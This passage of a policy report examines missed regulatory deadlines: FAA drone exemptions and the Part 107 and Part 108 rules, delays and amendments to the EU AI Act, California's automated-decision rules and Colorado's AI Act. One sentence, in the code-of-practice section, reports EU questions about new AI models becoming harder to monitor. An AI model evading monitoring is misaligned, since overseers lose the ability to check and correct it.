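At first, exemption holders also needed a separate certificate for the airspace they planned to use, which could take 60 days to get. In March 2015 the FAA gave all holders blanket permission to fly small drones in daylight below 200 feet, within sight and away from airports. *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016), a study of 2,732 exemptions, reports that approvals rose from 30 that month to 178 in April and averaged 349 a month from August to December. By March 2016 nearly 4,000 companies, institutions and individuals held an exemption.

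About three in five of the exemptions covered photography or film, and two in five covered real estate. Only about one in five covered farming, which the industry had expected to be the biggest market. Many petitions reused the text of earlier ones with few changes. By then the exemptions worked much like a general rule, except that the FAA still had to process each one.

Several groups lost out:

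- Most applicants were still without an exemption in the spring of 2016. The FAA had received more than 15,000 petitions by that April, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AUVSI Releases Interactive Analysis of Commercial UAS Exemptions* (2016).
- Small businesses needed somebody with a conventional pilot's licence, which meant paying for lessons in a crewed aircraft.
- Flight schools could not use their exemptions to train people. About one in nine exemptions listed training, but the FAA barred it until it had studied the risks.
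- Firms that wanted to fly beyond the operator's sight often tested abroad. Amazon went to Canada, among other places. One American test site opened a branch in Iceland, where approval could take ten days, compared with more than 90 at home.

Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom already had drone regulations by 2015. The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, because the United States had more than 300,000 private and business aircraft that drones had to avoid, while Britain had about 20,000. But that difference is a weaker excuse for delaying a rule that covered only low flights within sight.

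Nobody seems to have sued over the missed deadlines set in 2012. The exemptions are probably part of the reason, since a firm that wanted to fly drones could expect to get permission sooner by petitioning for an exemption than by suing.

### The small-drone rule

The FAA proposed the rule in February 2015, mainly under the authority of section 333 (FAA (2015)). It received more than 4,600 comments and published the final rule, known as Part 107, on 28 June 2016, more than 22 months after the August 2014 deadline. The rule took effect two months later. The table compares FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) with an early exemption granted to the construction company Clayco in December 2014.

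| | Clayco's exemption | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Individual, with 32 conditions | None needed away from controlled airspace |
| Pilot | Conventional pilot's licence | New certificate after a written test, for about $150 |
| Top speed | 43.4 knots | 87 knots |
| Height limit | 400 feet | 400 feet, or higher close to a structure |
| Second person watching the drone | Required | Optional |
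| Flights out of sight | Not allowed | Only with a waiver |

The rule largely follows the conditions attached to the exemptions, as a law firm noted on JD Supra (2016), and the FAA wrote that it had drawn on its experience with them. But the FAA had little of that experience when it proposed the rule. It had granted fewer than 60 exemptions, and the proposal already included the higher speed limit and the new pilot certificate. The thousands of exemptions that followed may have reassured officials, but the text changed only modestly. For example, the FAA lowered the height limit from 500 feet to 400 and allowed flights at twilight.

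Part 107 shows no sign of having been issued too early. No court struck it down, and the FAA's main amendment, in 2021, relaxed it to allow routine flights at night and over people. Because the technology was changing quickly, the FAA had also included a clause that let companies obtain waivers from most of the limits if they showed that their flights would be safe. The agency therefore continued to approve harder cases individually.

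### Two disputes about the FAA's power

Before the FAA issued its small-drone rule, it banned commercial drone flights through a policy statement issued without notice and comment. In June 2013 it fined Raphael Pirker $10,000, alleging that he had flown a drone recklessly while filming a university campus for pay. An administrative law judge threw out the fine in March 2014, holding that the machine was a "model aircraft" to which no binding FAA regulation applied.

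The FAA appealed to the full National Transportation Safety Board in *Huerta v. Pirker*. In November 2014 the board ruled that drones are aircraft and that the rule against careless or reckless flying applies to them. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault. The board did not decide whether the FAA could ban commercial flights through a policy statement, so the legal basis for requiring exemptions stayed uncertain until Part 107 replaced that requirement.

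Congress had chosen to let hobbyists govern themselves. Section 336 of the 2012 Act barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown for fun if the owner followed a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines and kept out of the way of crewed aircraft. The FAA could still penalise anyone who endangered other aircraft.

This arrangement became harder to sustain as drones became cheap. The FAA received 97 reports of drone incidents in February and March 2015, up from three in the same months of 2014, although greater awareness probably explains part of the rise. On 16 December 2015, during the Christmas sales season, it issued an interim final rule requiring owners to register drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (FAA (2015)).

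A hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the registration rule for model aircraft in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017). The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it was only starting to enforce this requirement against hobbyists. The court held that the FAA had made a new rule about model aircraft, which Congress had prohibited in section 336. Congress restored the registration rule that December and repealed section 336 in 2018.

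The registration rule is poor evidence against deadlines, although the FAA hurried it and lost in court within 18 months. Congress had set no date for it, and the FAA lost because it lacked the power to make the rule. A comment period would have made the objection public, but the FAA already knew about section 336 and thought registration fell outside it.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

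The requirement to keep a drone in sight rules out most deliveries and long inspections of pipelines or power lines. A firm can ask the FAA to waive the requirement, but not for carrying other people's goods for pay, according to a guide by the law firm Rupprecht Law. Delivery companies therefore need an exemption under the successor to section 333.

Congress ordered a general rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which became law on 16 May 2024. A Senate committee aide told DRONELIFE (2024) that this requirement was the "crown jewel" of the Act's drone provisions. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, gave the FAA four months to propose the rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finalize it. Four months would be very little time to start from scratch, but the FAA was already working on the subject and had received recommendations from an advisory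 committee in 2022.

The FAA missed the first deadline, 16 September 2024. Leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2024) complained in a letter the next month. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to propose the rule within 30 days. As with hearing aids, the agency acted soon after the White House order, publishing the proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August, nearly 11 months late.

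The FAA had 16 months from publishing the proposed rule to issue the final one, so publishing the proposal late moved the deadline for the final rule to 7 December 2026. If the FAA had proposed the rule on time, the final version would have been due in January 2026, the date given in the House committee's letter.

The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone. This would not apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). By making pilots carry equipment that drones can detect, the proposal partly avoids the detection problem that the auditors described in 2014. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect every aircraft, with or without such equipment.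 This position has some support in the statute, which directed the FAA to consider the limitations of aircraft such as hot air balloons.

In September 2025 the FAA refused requests for more time to comment (FAA 2025), but in January 2026 it reopened comments on right of way and on the broadcasting equipment. The pilots' association had asked for a revised proposal, which would have taken longer. Reopening comments was a sensible compromise, and it should make the final rule easier to defend in court. GAO has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions, so the pilots' safety concerns have some basis.

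The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The review was still under way when the deadline passed on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). That day the drone industry's trade association called for immediate publication and said operators had "built their plans around" the date. It also wants a clear route into the new system for companies that already hold waivers. The FAA has started another trial programme, covering drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

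### Whether the FAA got faster

| | Small drones | Flights beyond sight |
|---|---|---|
| Congress orders the rule | February 2012 | May 2024 |
| FAA publishes the proposal | 36 months later | Under 15 months later |
| FAA publishes the final rule | 16 months after the proposal | Not published after 16 months |
| Total time | 52 months | Almost 31 months so far |

The FAA took less than half as long to reach a proposal the second time, even though the subject was harder. Some of the gain is due to when Congress acted, since the FAA had already been working on both subjects for years. But the agency also made real progress between the two rounds, helped by a decade of waivers and exemptions and by pressure from the White House.

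The rulemaking has not moved faster from proposal to final rule, but the FAA may not be responsible. The agency held a second comment period and finished its draft 11 months after the proposal. If the White House review had taken the usual maximum of 90 days, the rule could have come out in October 2026, two months early. The review may have run long because the draft had problems or other departments objected to it. The Act sets no deadline for the White House.

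## The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, firms' duties begin on dates fixed in the law, even if the standards, guidance and authorities they depend on are not ready. Commercial drone operators faced the opposite problem, because they could not fly until the FAA had written its rules or made an exception for them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it three years later, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds firms directly in every member state. Its duties start in stages, and legislators moved some of the dates in July 2026:

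| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a new ban on "nudification" tools and AI-made child abuse material started on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, including the marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking |
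| High-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI. This category covers listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. It also covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or is itself such a product.

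### What firms were waiting for

The Act states most high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a provider (a firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and let people oversee the system. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A standard goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, naming the legal requirements that the standards should cover.
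2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its members are experts from industry, universities and civil society.
3. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment on each draft at a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act.
5. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

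From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that suspects a breach. Firms may ignore the standards, but then they must work out for themselves what "appropriate" means and risk an authority disagreeing later.

Firms also needed guidelines from the Commission on which systems count as high-risk, and national authorities to enforce the Act. Some products must pass an assessment by an independent testing organisation that a national authority has already approved.

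### Due dates and deliveries

| What firms needed | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One by October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Several countries still had gaps in February 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |

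The Commission's request set the dates for the standards, and the Act itself set the other three. The Commission made the request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts did much of their drafting while the Act's text was still changing. The Commission aligned the request with the final Act only in June 2025, when it also gave the standards bodies until August. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed that date too.

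The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems compliant. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas. Quality management was probably one of the easier ones, since it concerns how a firm organises its work and does not require testing how well an AI system performs. In October the standards on the other subjects, such as accuracy and human oversight, were still under development.

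The European Commission missed its deadline for guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems because, it said, it was still working through months of feedback. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) 75 days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) said the consultation ran until 23 July and read the draft as bringing substantially more systems into the high-risk category. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Adoption at the end of the year would be almost eleven months late.

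Some member states were also late. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported in early 2026 that, six months after the deadline, several had still not designated the bodies that would enforce the Act.

Even where the Commission kept the start date, its guidance came late. It published guidelines on the banned practices two days after the bans took effect in February 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it adopted the final guidelines on transparency on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the transparency duties began.

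### Moving the start date

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify EU technology law (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Under the proposal, the Commission would issue a decision once enough standards and guidance were available. The rules for listed uses would start six months after that decision, and the rules for regulated products twelve months after it. If the Commission issued no decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

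The stablecoin law of 2025 sets its start date in much the same way. This approach protects the public sooner if the standards bodies work quickly. But firms would have had only about six months' notice of the date, and the Commission would have decided for itself when the preparations were good enough.

Parliament and the Council removed the link to the standards and made the two latest permitted dates the fixed start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The two presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

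Firms therefore had to prepare for eight months for a date that would probably move but legally had not. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, called the date "clunky and uncertain". Firms that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained little from it, while those that counted on the postponement saved the money. This may affect how seriously firms treat the next deadline.

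The amendment does not provide for another delay, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are missing, unless legislators step in again. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The Commission took about three months to review and reference EN 18286, so standards published in late December 2026 might have legal effect by April 2027. Providers would then have about eight months to apply them, which is workable, but any serious delay would recreate the problem of 2026.

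Legislators also responded to the missed deadlines by setting several new ones. The Commission has until August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product law and to identify which duties firms can skip because other laws already cover them. The Act had also required the Commission to issue a binding template by February 2026 for the plans that providers use to monitor their systems after sale. The amendment replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

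### The case for the delay and the case against

Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the standards were "not ready" and that firms needed legal certainty. The European Commission had argued that standards are voluntary but decisive, because companies use them to learn what to do and authorities use them to learn what to check. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause on similar grounds, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026).

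Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the industry group Chamber of Progress asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". The complaint is reasonable, because a small firm selling software that sorts job applications could not have known in early 2026 which tests would satisfy its regulator or, in some countries, who its regulator was.

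Critics mostly accepted that the preparations were late but blamed the Commission for the delay. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, told Andrews that the Commission seemed more focused on changing the law than on meeting its requirements. The guidelines on high-risk systems had been fixed "from the very letter of the law", she said, and without them the clarity they were supposed to provide was missing. Some members of Parliament asked how much large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of pressure from the American government to loosen European rules.

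In November 2025 more than 100 civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay leaves people who apply for jobs, loans or university places with less protection, because for another sixteen months the Act will not require providers of the systems that rank them to test for bias. Other laws still protect them, notably those on discrimination and data protection, but rejected applicants usually have to discover the problem before they can use those laws.

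The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also widened the exemption for systems already on the market. The rules do not apply to a system that was on sale before the start date unless its design changes significantly, and the amendment moved the cut-off for this exemption along with the start date. A provider can therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Because software changes often, many providers may lose the exemption sooner than they expect, but the exemption also gives firms a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Legislators could have avoided widening it by postponing the duties and leaving the cut-off at August 2026.

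If standards bodies miss their deadline, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, and firms that follow them get the same legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not written any when it proposed the delay. The power to write specifications resembles the hammers in American environmental and food law, but it has no effect unless the Commission chooses to use it. The Commission also lacks the technical staff to write ten sets of specifications quickly. A mandatory fallback might have pushed the standards bodies to finish, or the specifications might have been as late as the standards.

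The postponement seems justified for requirements that depend on technical tests, such as those for accuracy and robustness. It is harder to justify for duties that firms could have met by reading the Act alone, such as keeping logs, writing instructions for users and registering the system in a public database. Legislators postponed almost all of the high-risk chapter together, which was simpler and much quicker to negotiate.

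### Shortcuts at the standards bodies

The pressure to finish also changed how CEN and CENELEC write standards. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the final vote. They would hold comments from the enquiry for the next version, which JTC 21 would start immediately after publication.

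The obvious objection to the shortcut is that an expert could point out a real mistake during the enquiry and the standard could still be published uncorrected. A firm that followed the flawed text would meanwhile be legally presumed to comply. The procedure is closer to an American interim final rule than to ordinary notice and comment.

Another objection concerns who drafts the standards. JTC 21 is open to a wide range of groups, but experts who can attend many technical meetings often work for companies that pay for their time. A small group drawn from the most active members may therefore represent industry more heavily than the full committee does. ETUC says ongoing standards projects are confidential, which also makes the process hard for outsiders to check. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent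 and inclusive the work on AI standards is.

CEN and CENELEC reply that the drafting group only consolidates the texts, that each draft goes back to the ordinary working groups before the enquiry, and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. They also say they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standard-setting. The Commission provides a further safeguard by reviewing each standard before it publishes the reference, but its officials check whether the standard matches the Act and may miss a technical weakness.

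It is too early to say whether any AI standard was published prematurely. A quick revision would normally suggest that one was, but the standards bodies planned these revisions in advance, so their content will be better evidence than their timing. If the second version of a standard corrects errors that commenters found before the first came out, skipping the final vote will have done harm. The new start dates have also weakened the reason for skipping it. A final vote takes a couple of months, and the first high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so there may be time for one.

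The Act itself shows some signs of haste. Legislators amended it less than two years after it entered into force, before most of its duties for high-risk systems had applied. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the original did not make clear to providers whether their systems were covered. They also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, which had applied since February 2025. Firms must now take measures that support a sufficient level of knowledge but no longer have to ensure it. Some of these changes respond to industry pressure more than to drafting mistakes, so they are mixed evidence of haste. Legislators left the chapter on general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council had added during negotiations, largely unchanged.

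### Suing a European institution for doing nothing

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides a remedy for missed deadlines, called the action for failure to act. The complainant must first formally call on the institution to act. If the institution has not taken a position within two months, the complainant has another two months to go to court. Member states and EU institutions can sue without showing that the delay harmed them. Firms and individuals have much narrower rights and cannot sue over a missing recommendation or opinion.

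The leading case on a missed rulemaking deadline is *Sweden v Commission* (2015). A 2012 regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. After criticism of its draft, the Commission decided to study the draft's economic effects before going further. Sweden sued in July 2014, supported by Parliament, the Council and four other countries.

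The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in December 2015, holding that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty to adopt the criteria by the deadline. The regulation did not require a study of economic effects, and the Commission's decision to carry one out did not excuse it for missing the deadline. Like the American courts that enforce deadlines strictly, the General Court refused to weigh the Commission's reasons for delay.

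The judgment was a much weaker remedy than an American court could have given, because an EU court does not set a new deadline. It can declare that an institution has failed to act, and the institution must then comply. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, 21 months after it lost, and they applied from June 2018. In the meantime, a stopgap definition in the regulation covered some of the chemicals. Congress could have included similar stopgaps in several American statutes, which would have given regulators at least a rough definition to apply.

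No similar case over the AI Act's missed dates seems to have reached the EU courts. Each of the late items would have presented a different obstacle:

- **Standards:** CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so nobody can bring an action for failure to act against them. The Commission can only withdraw or change its request, or write common specifications.
- **Guidelines:** the Act gave the Commission a clear date, and a government or Parliament could have sued. It is less certain that the court would enforce a duty to publish a document that binds nobody. A firm would almost certainly have failed.
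- **National authorities:** the Commission can take a member state to court for breaching EU law, but such cases usually take years, and the court normally imposes a fine only after a second judgment.

A suit would also have been slow. The General Court took about 17 months to decide Sweden's case, so a government that sued in spring 2026 might have waited until late 2027 for a ruling. The national governments and Parliament, which could have sued most easily, were meanwhile negotiating the postponement. A later start date was also more useful than a judgment to the businesses that most wanted the guidelines.

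### The code of practice

An industry code has most clearly filled the gap left by missing standards in the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document how they built each one and adopt a policy on copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act left the details of how to meet these duties to a code of practice until harmonised standards are ready.

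The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts, and the model providers had separate workshops with the experts. The final version has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It came out ten weeks late, which left providers 23 days to study it before their duties began.

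The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties started. By then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had agreed to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

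If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules instead. This gave companies a reason to negotiate, since binding rules written by officials might have suited them less than a code they had helped to shape. But the threat was not very strong, because the Commission was not obliged to use the power and, unlike the FDA with its food labels, had no draft rules to put into force.

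In 2026, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and make it valid throughout the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and can still impose common rules as a fallback.

For the first year, the code came close to self-governance. The duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not fine a model provider until 2 August 2026. It also announced that it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that broke its promises in that period risked only its reputation and perhaps a private lawsuit.

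Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

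The Commission therefore has the powers of a regulator, but it depends heavily on what companies tell it. That month, three research and advocacy groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed an open letter pointing out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to use its full range of sanctions if the answers were unsatisfactory. Enforcement had already drawn criticism in October over its pace and resources (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

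The code of practice for general-purpose models was supposed to be temporary, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those models. The high-risk standards took more than three years from the first request to the first reference in the Official Journal. At that pace, the code would remain the main guide to the rules for the most powerful models until about 2030.

High-risk systems have only a weaker substitute, the AI Pact. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes it as a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the Act's main duties early. In September 2024, more than 100 companies signed its pledges, which include identifying which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk. Until the high-risk duties apply, the Commission cannot penalise a company for breaking a pledge.

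## American AI laws already enacted

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Leaving aside state laws on developers of the most advanced models, the American record on AI deadlines comes mostly from Colorado, a California privacy law, and federal directives on how government agencies use AI. Colorado, like the European Union, postponed its main AI law shortly before firms had to comply, and did so twice.

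### California's late privacy rules

In November 2020 Californians approved a ballot initiative that strengthened the state's consumer privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to implement it. The agency had to write rules by 1 July 2022 on a long list of subjects, including automated decision-making, such as software that scores job or loan applicants. It could start enforcing the new provisions a year later.

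The agency had to hire staff before it could write the rules, and its executive director started in October 2021, nine months before they were due. The agency finished a first set of rules on 29 March 2023, almost nine months late, and left out automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. This left firms three months to prepare instead of the year they had expected.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued and mainly won a delay in enforcement, whereas plaintiffs in deadline cases usually want the regulator to hurry. According to Jenner & Block's *California Consumer Privacy Act Rules*, Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento County Superior Court reasoned that firms were entitled to a year between the rules and their enforcement, because the law required rules by July 2022 and barred enforcement until a year after that. In June 2023 he postponed enforcement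 of the new rules to 29 March 2024 and gave any later rules a one-year delay too. He did not set a deadline for rules on the three missing subjects.

On 9 February 2024, the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial court's enforcement delay in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County*. The judges acknowledged that the agency had missed its deadline but found no "explicit and forceful language" that barred enforcement until a year after the rules were final, as Inside Privacy's *California Appeals Court Vacates Enforcement Delay of CPPA Regulations* reports. The initiative's drafters could have tied enforcement to the final rules, but they tied it to a calendar date. Federal courts take a similar approach under *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal*.

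The ruling came seven weeks before the postponement would have ended, so the Chamber's members kept most of the extra time. The ruling had a bigger effect on future rules. Foley & Lardner's *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power* warned that firms might get far less than a year to comply with the automated-decision rules. The agency later chose to give them fifteen months.

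In the meantime, the attorney general's older rules stayed in force and covered most privacy matters, and he reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over customers' requests to opt out, according to Ropes & Gray's *California Court of Appeal Restores CPPA Authority to Enforce Privacy Regulations* (2024). The new agency had opened investigations by then but had not fined anyone.

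Automated decisions were different because the initiative itself created no duties concerning them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the provision "essentially a placeholder". Until the agency wrote its rules, each company decided what to tell people about its scoring software, within the limits of discrimination law and other general statutes. The Chamber could have pressed for a date for the missing rules, but its members had little reason to want them sooner.

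### How the automated-decision rules shrank

The agency's staff published a first draft of rules on automated decisions in late 2023, and its board began formal rulemaking in November 2024. The board adopted a much narrower version in July 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations approved it on 23 September 2025, more than three years after the deadline.

| | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
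|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Tools that replace a human decision or "substantially facilitate" it, for example with a score that is a key factor | Tools that replace or substantially replace a human decision |
| Uses covered | Significant decisions about people, targeted advertising, some monitoring of workers, students and public places, and some training of AI systems | Significant decisions about people |
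| Areas of life | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries | Finance, housing, education, employment and health care |

The first change matters most. Under the final rules, a company avoids the duties if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many hiring and lending tools only make recommendations, so an employer that trains its reviewers properly can probably stay outside the rules. Where the rules apply, the company must notify people before using the tool and explain, if they ask, how it reached its output. With some exceptions, the company must also let them either opt out or appeal to a human, but it can choose which to offer.

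Business groups had lobbied hard for a narrower text, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 urging it to avoid unintended consequences. Alastair Mactaggart, who sponsored the 2020 initiative and sat on the agency's board, also thought the draft went too far, and his objection is harder to dismiss as industry pressure. But narrowing the text also removed protection from people whose applications a human reviewer approves or rejects based largely on a score.

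It is unclear whether the delay made the rules better. A rule finished in July 2022 would have predated ChatGPT, but it might still have aged well, because the final definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace a human decision, whatever type of model it uses. Californians will get these rights on 1 January 2027, four and a half years after the rules were due.

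### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set a deadline for firms to comply but none for the attorney general to write rules. From 1 February 2026, developers and users of "high-risk" AI would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The attorney general could write rules but did not have to, so nobody could have sued over their absence. The Act partly made up for this by naming existing frameworks that firms could base their risk management on, including one from the federal standards agency NIST.

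Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They failed to agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to delay the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Government Technology reported that the new start date was 30 June 2026.

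By April 2026 there were still no rules, and the legislature had no bill with two weeks left in its session. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the department's request as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The plaintiffs argued that the Act violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their products.

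Phil Weiser, the attorney general, did not fight for the start date. He joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to pause the case, and the motion, quoted by Proskauer, stated that he would write no rules until the legislative session ended and would not enforce the law until the rulemaking was over. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, granted the pause on these terms:

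- Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block the law.
- xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.
- Both terms also apply to any law that replaced the 2024 Act in that session.

Legislators did replace it, with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Polis signed on 14 May and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the required risk programmes and impact assessments. Instead, a firm must tell people when it uses an automated tool that "materially influences" an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and must let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. EPIC, a privacy campaign group,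 objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Companies that had built risk programmes for the June date had partly wasted their money, as some European firms did.

### Rules due on the day the duties begin

Colorado's 2026 law made the attorney general's rulemaking mandatory instead of optional. He "shall adopt" rules on the explanations and the rights to correction and review by 1 January 2027, the same day firms must start complying. Even rules adopted on time could therefore leave firms no time to prepare. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

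The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out a timetable that began with informal comments until 13 July and a formal draft on 11 August. The department also chose to write rules for a new chatbot safety law in the same proceeding, although that law does not require any. The department promised a revised draft by 23 September, released one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

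Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw's objection that such a statement binds nobody is strong, especially since Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and a successor will do most of the enforcing. The law itself gives firms more protection, because until 2030 the attorney general must usually allow them 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

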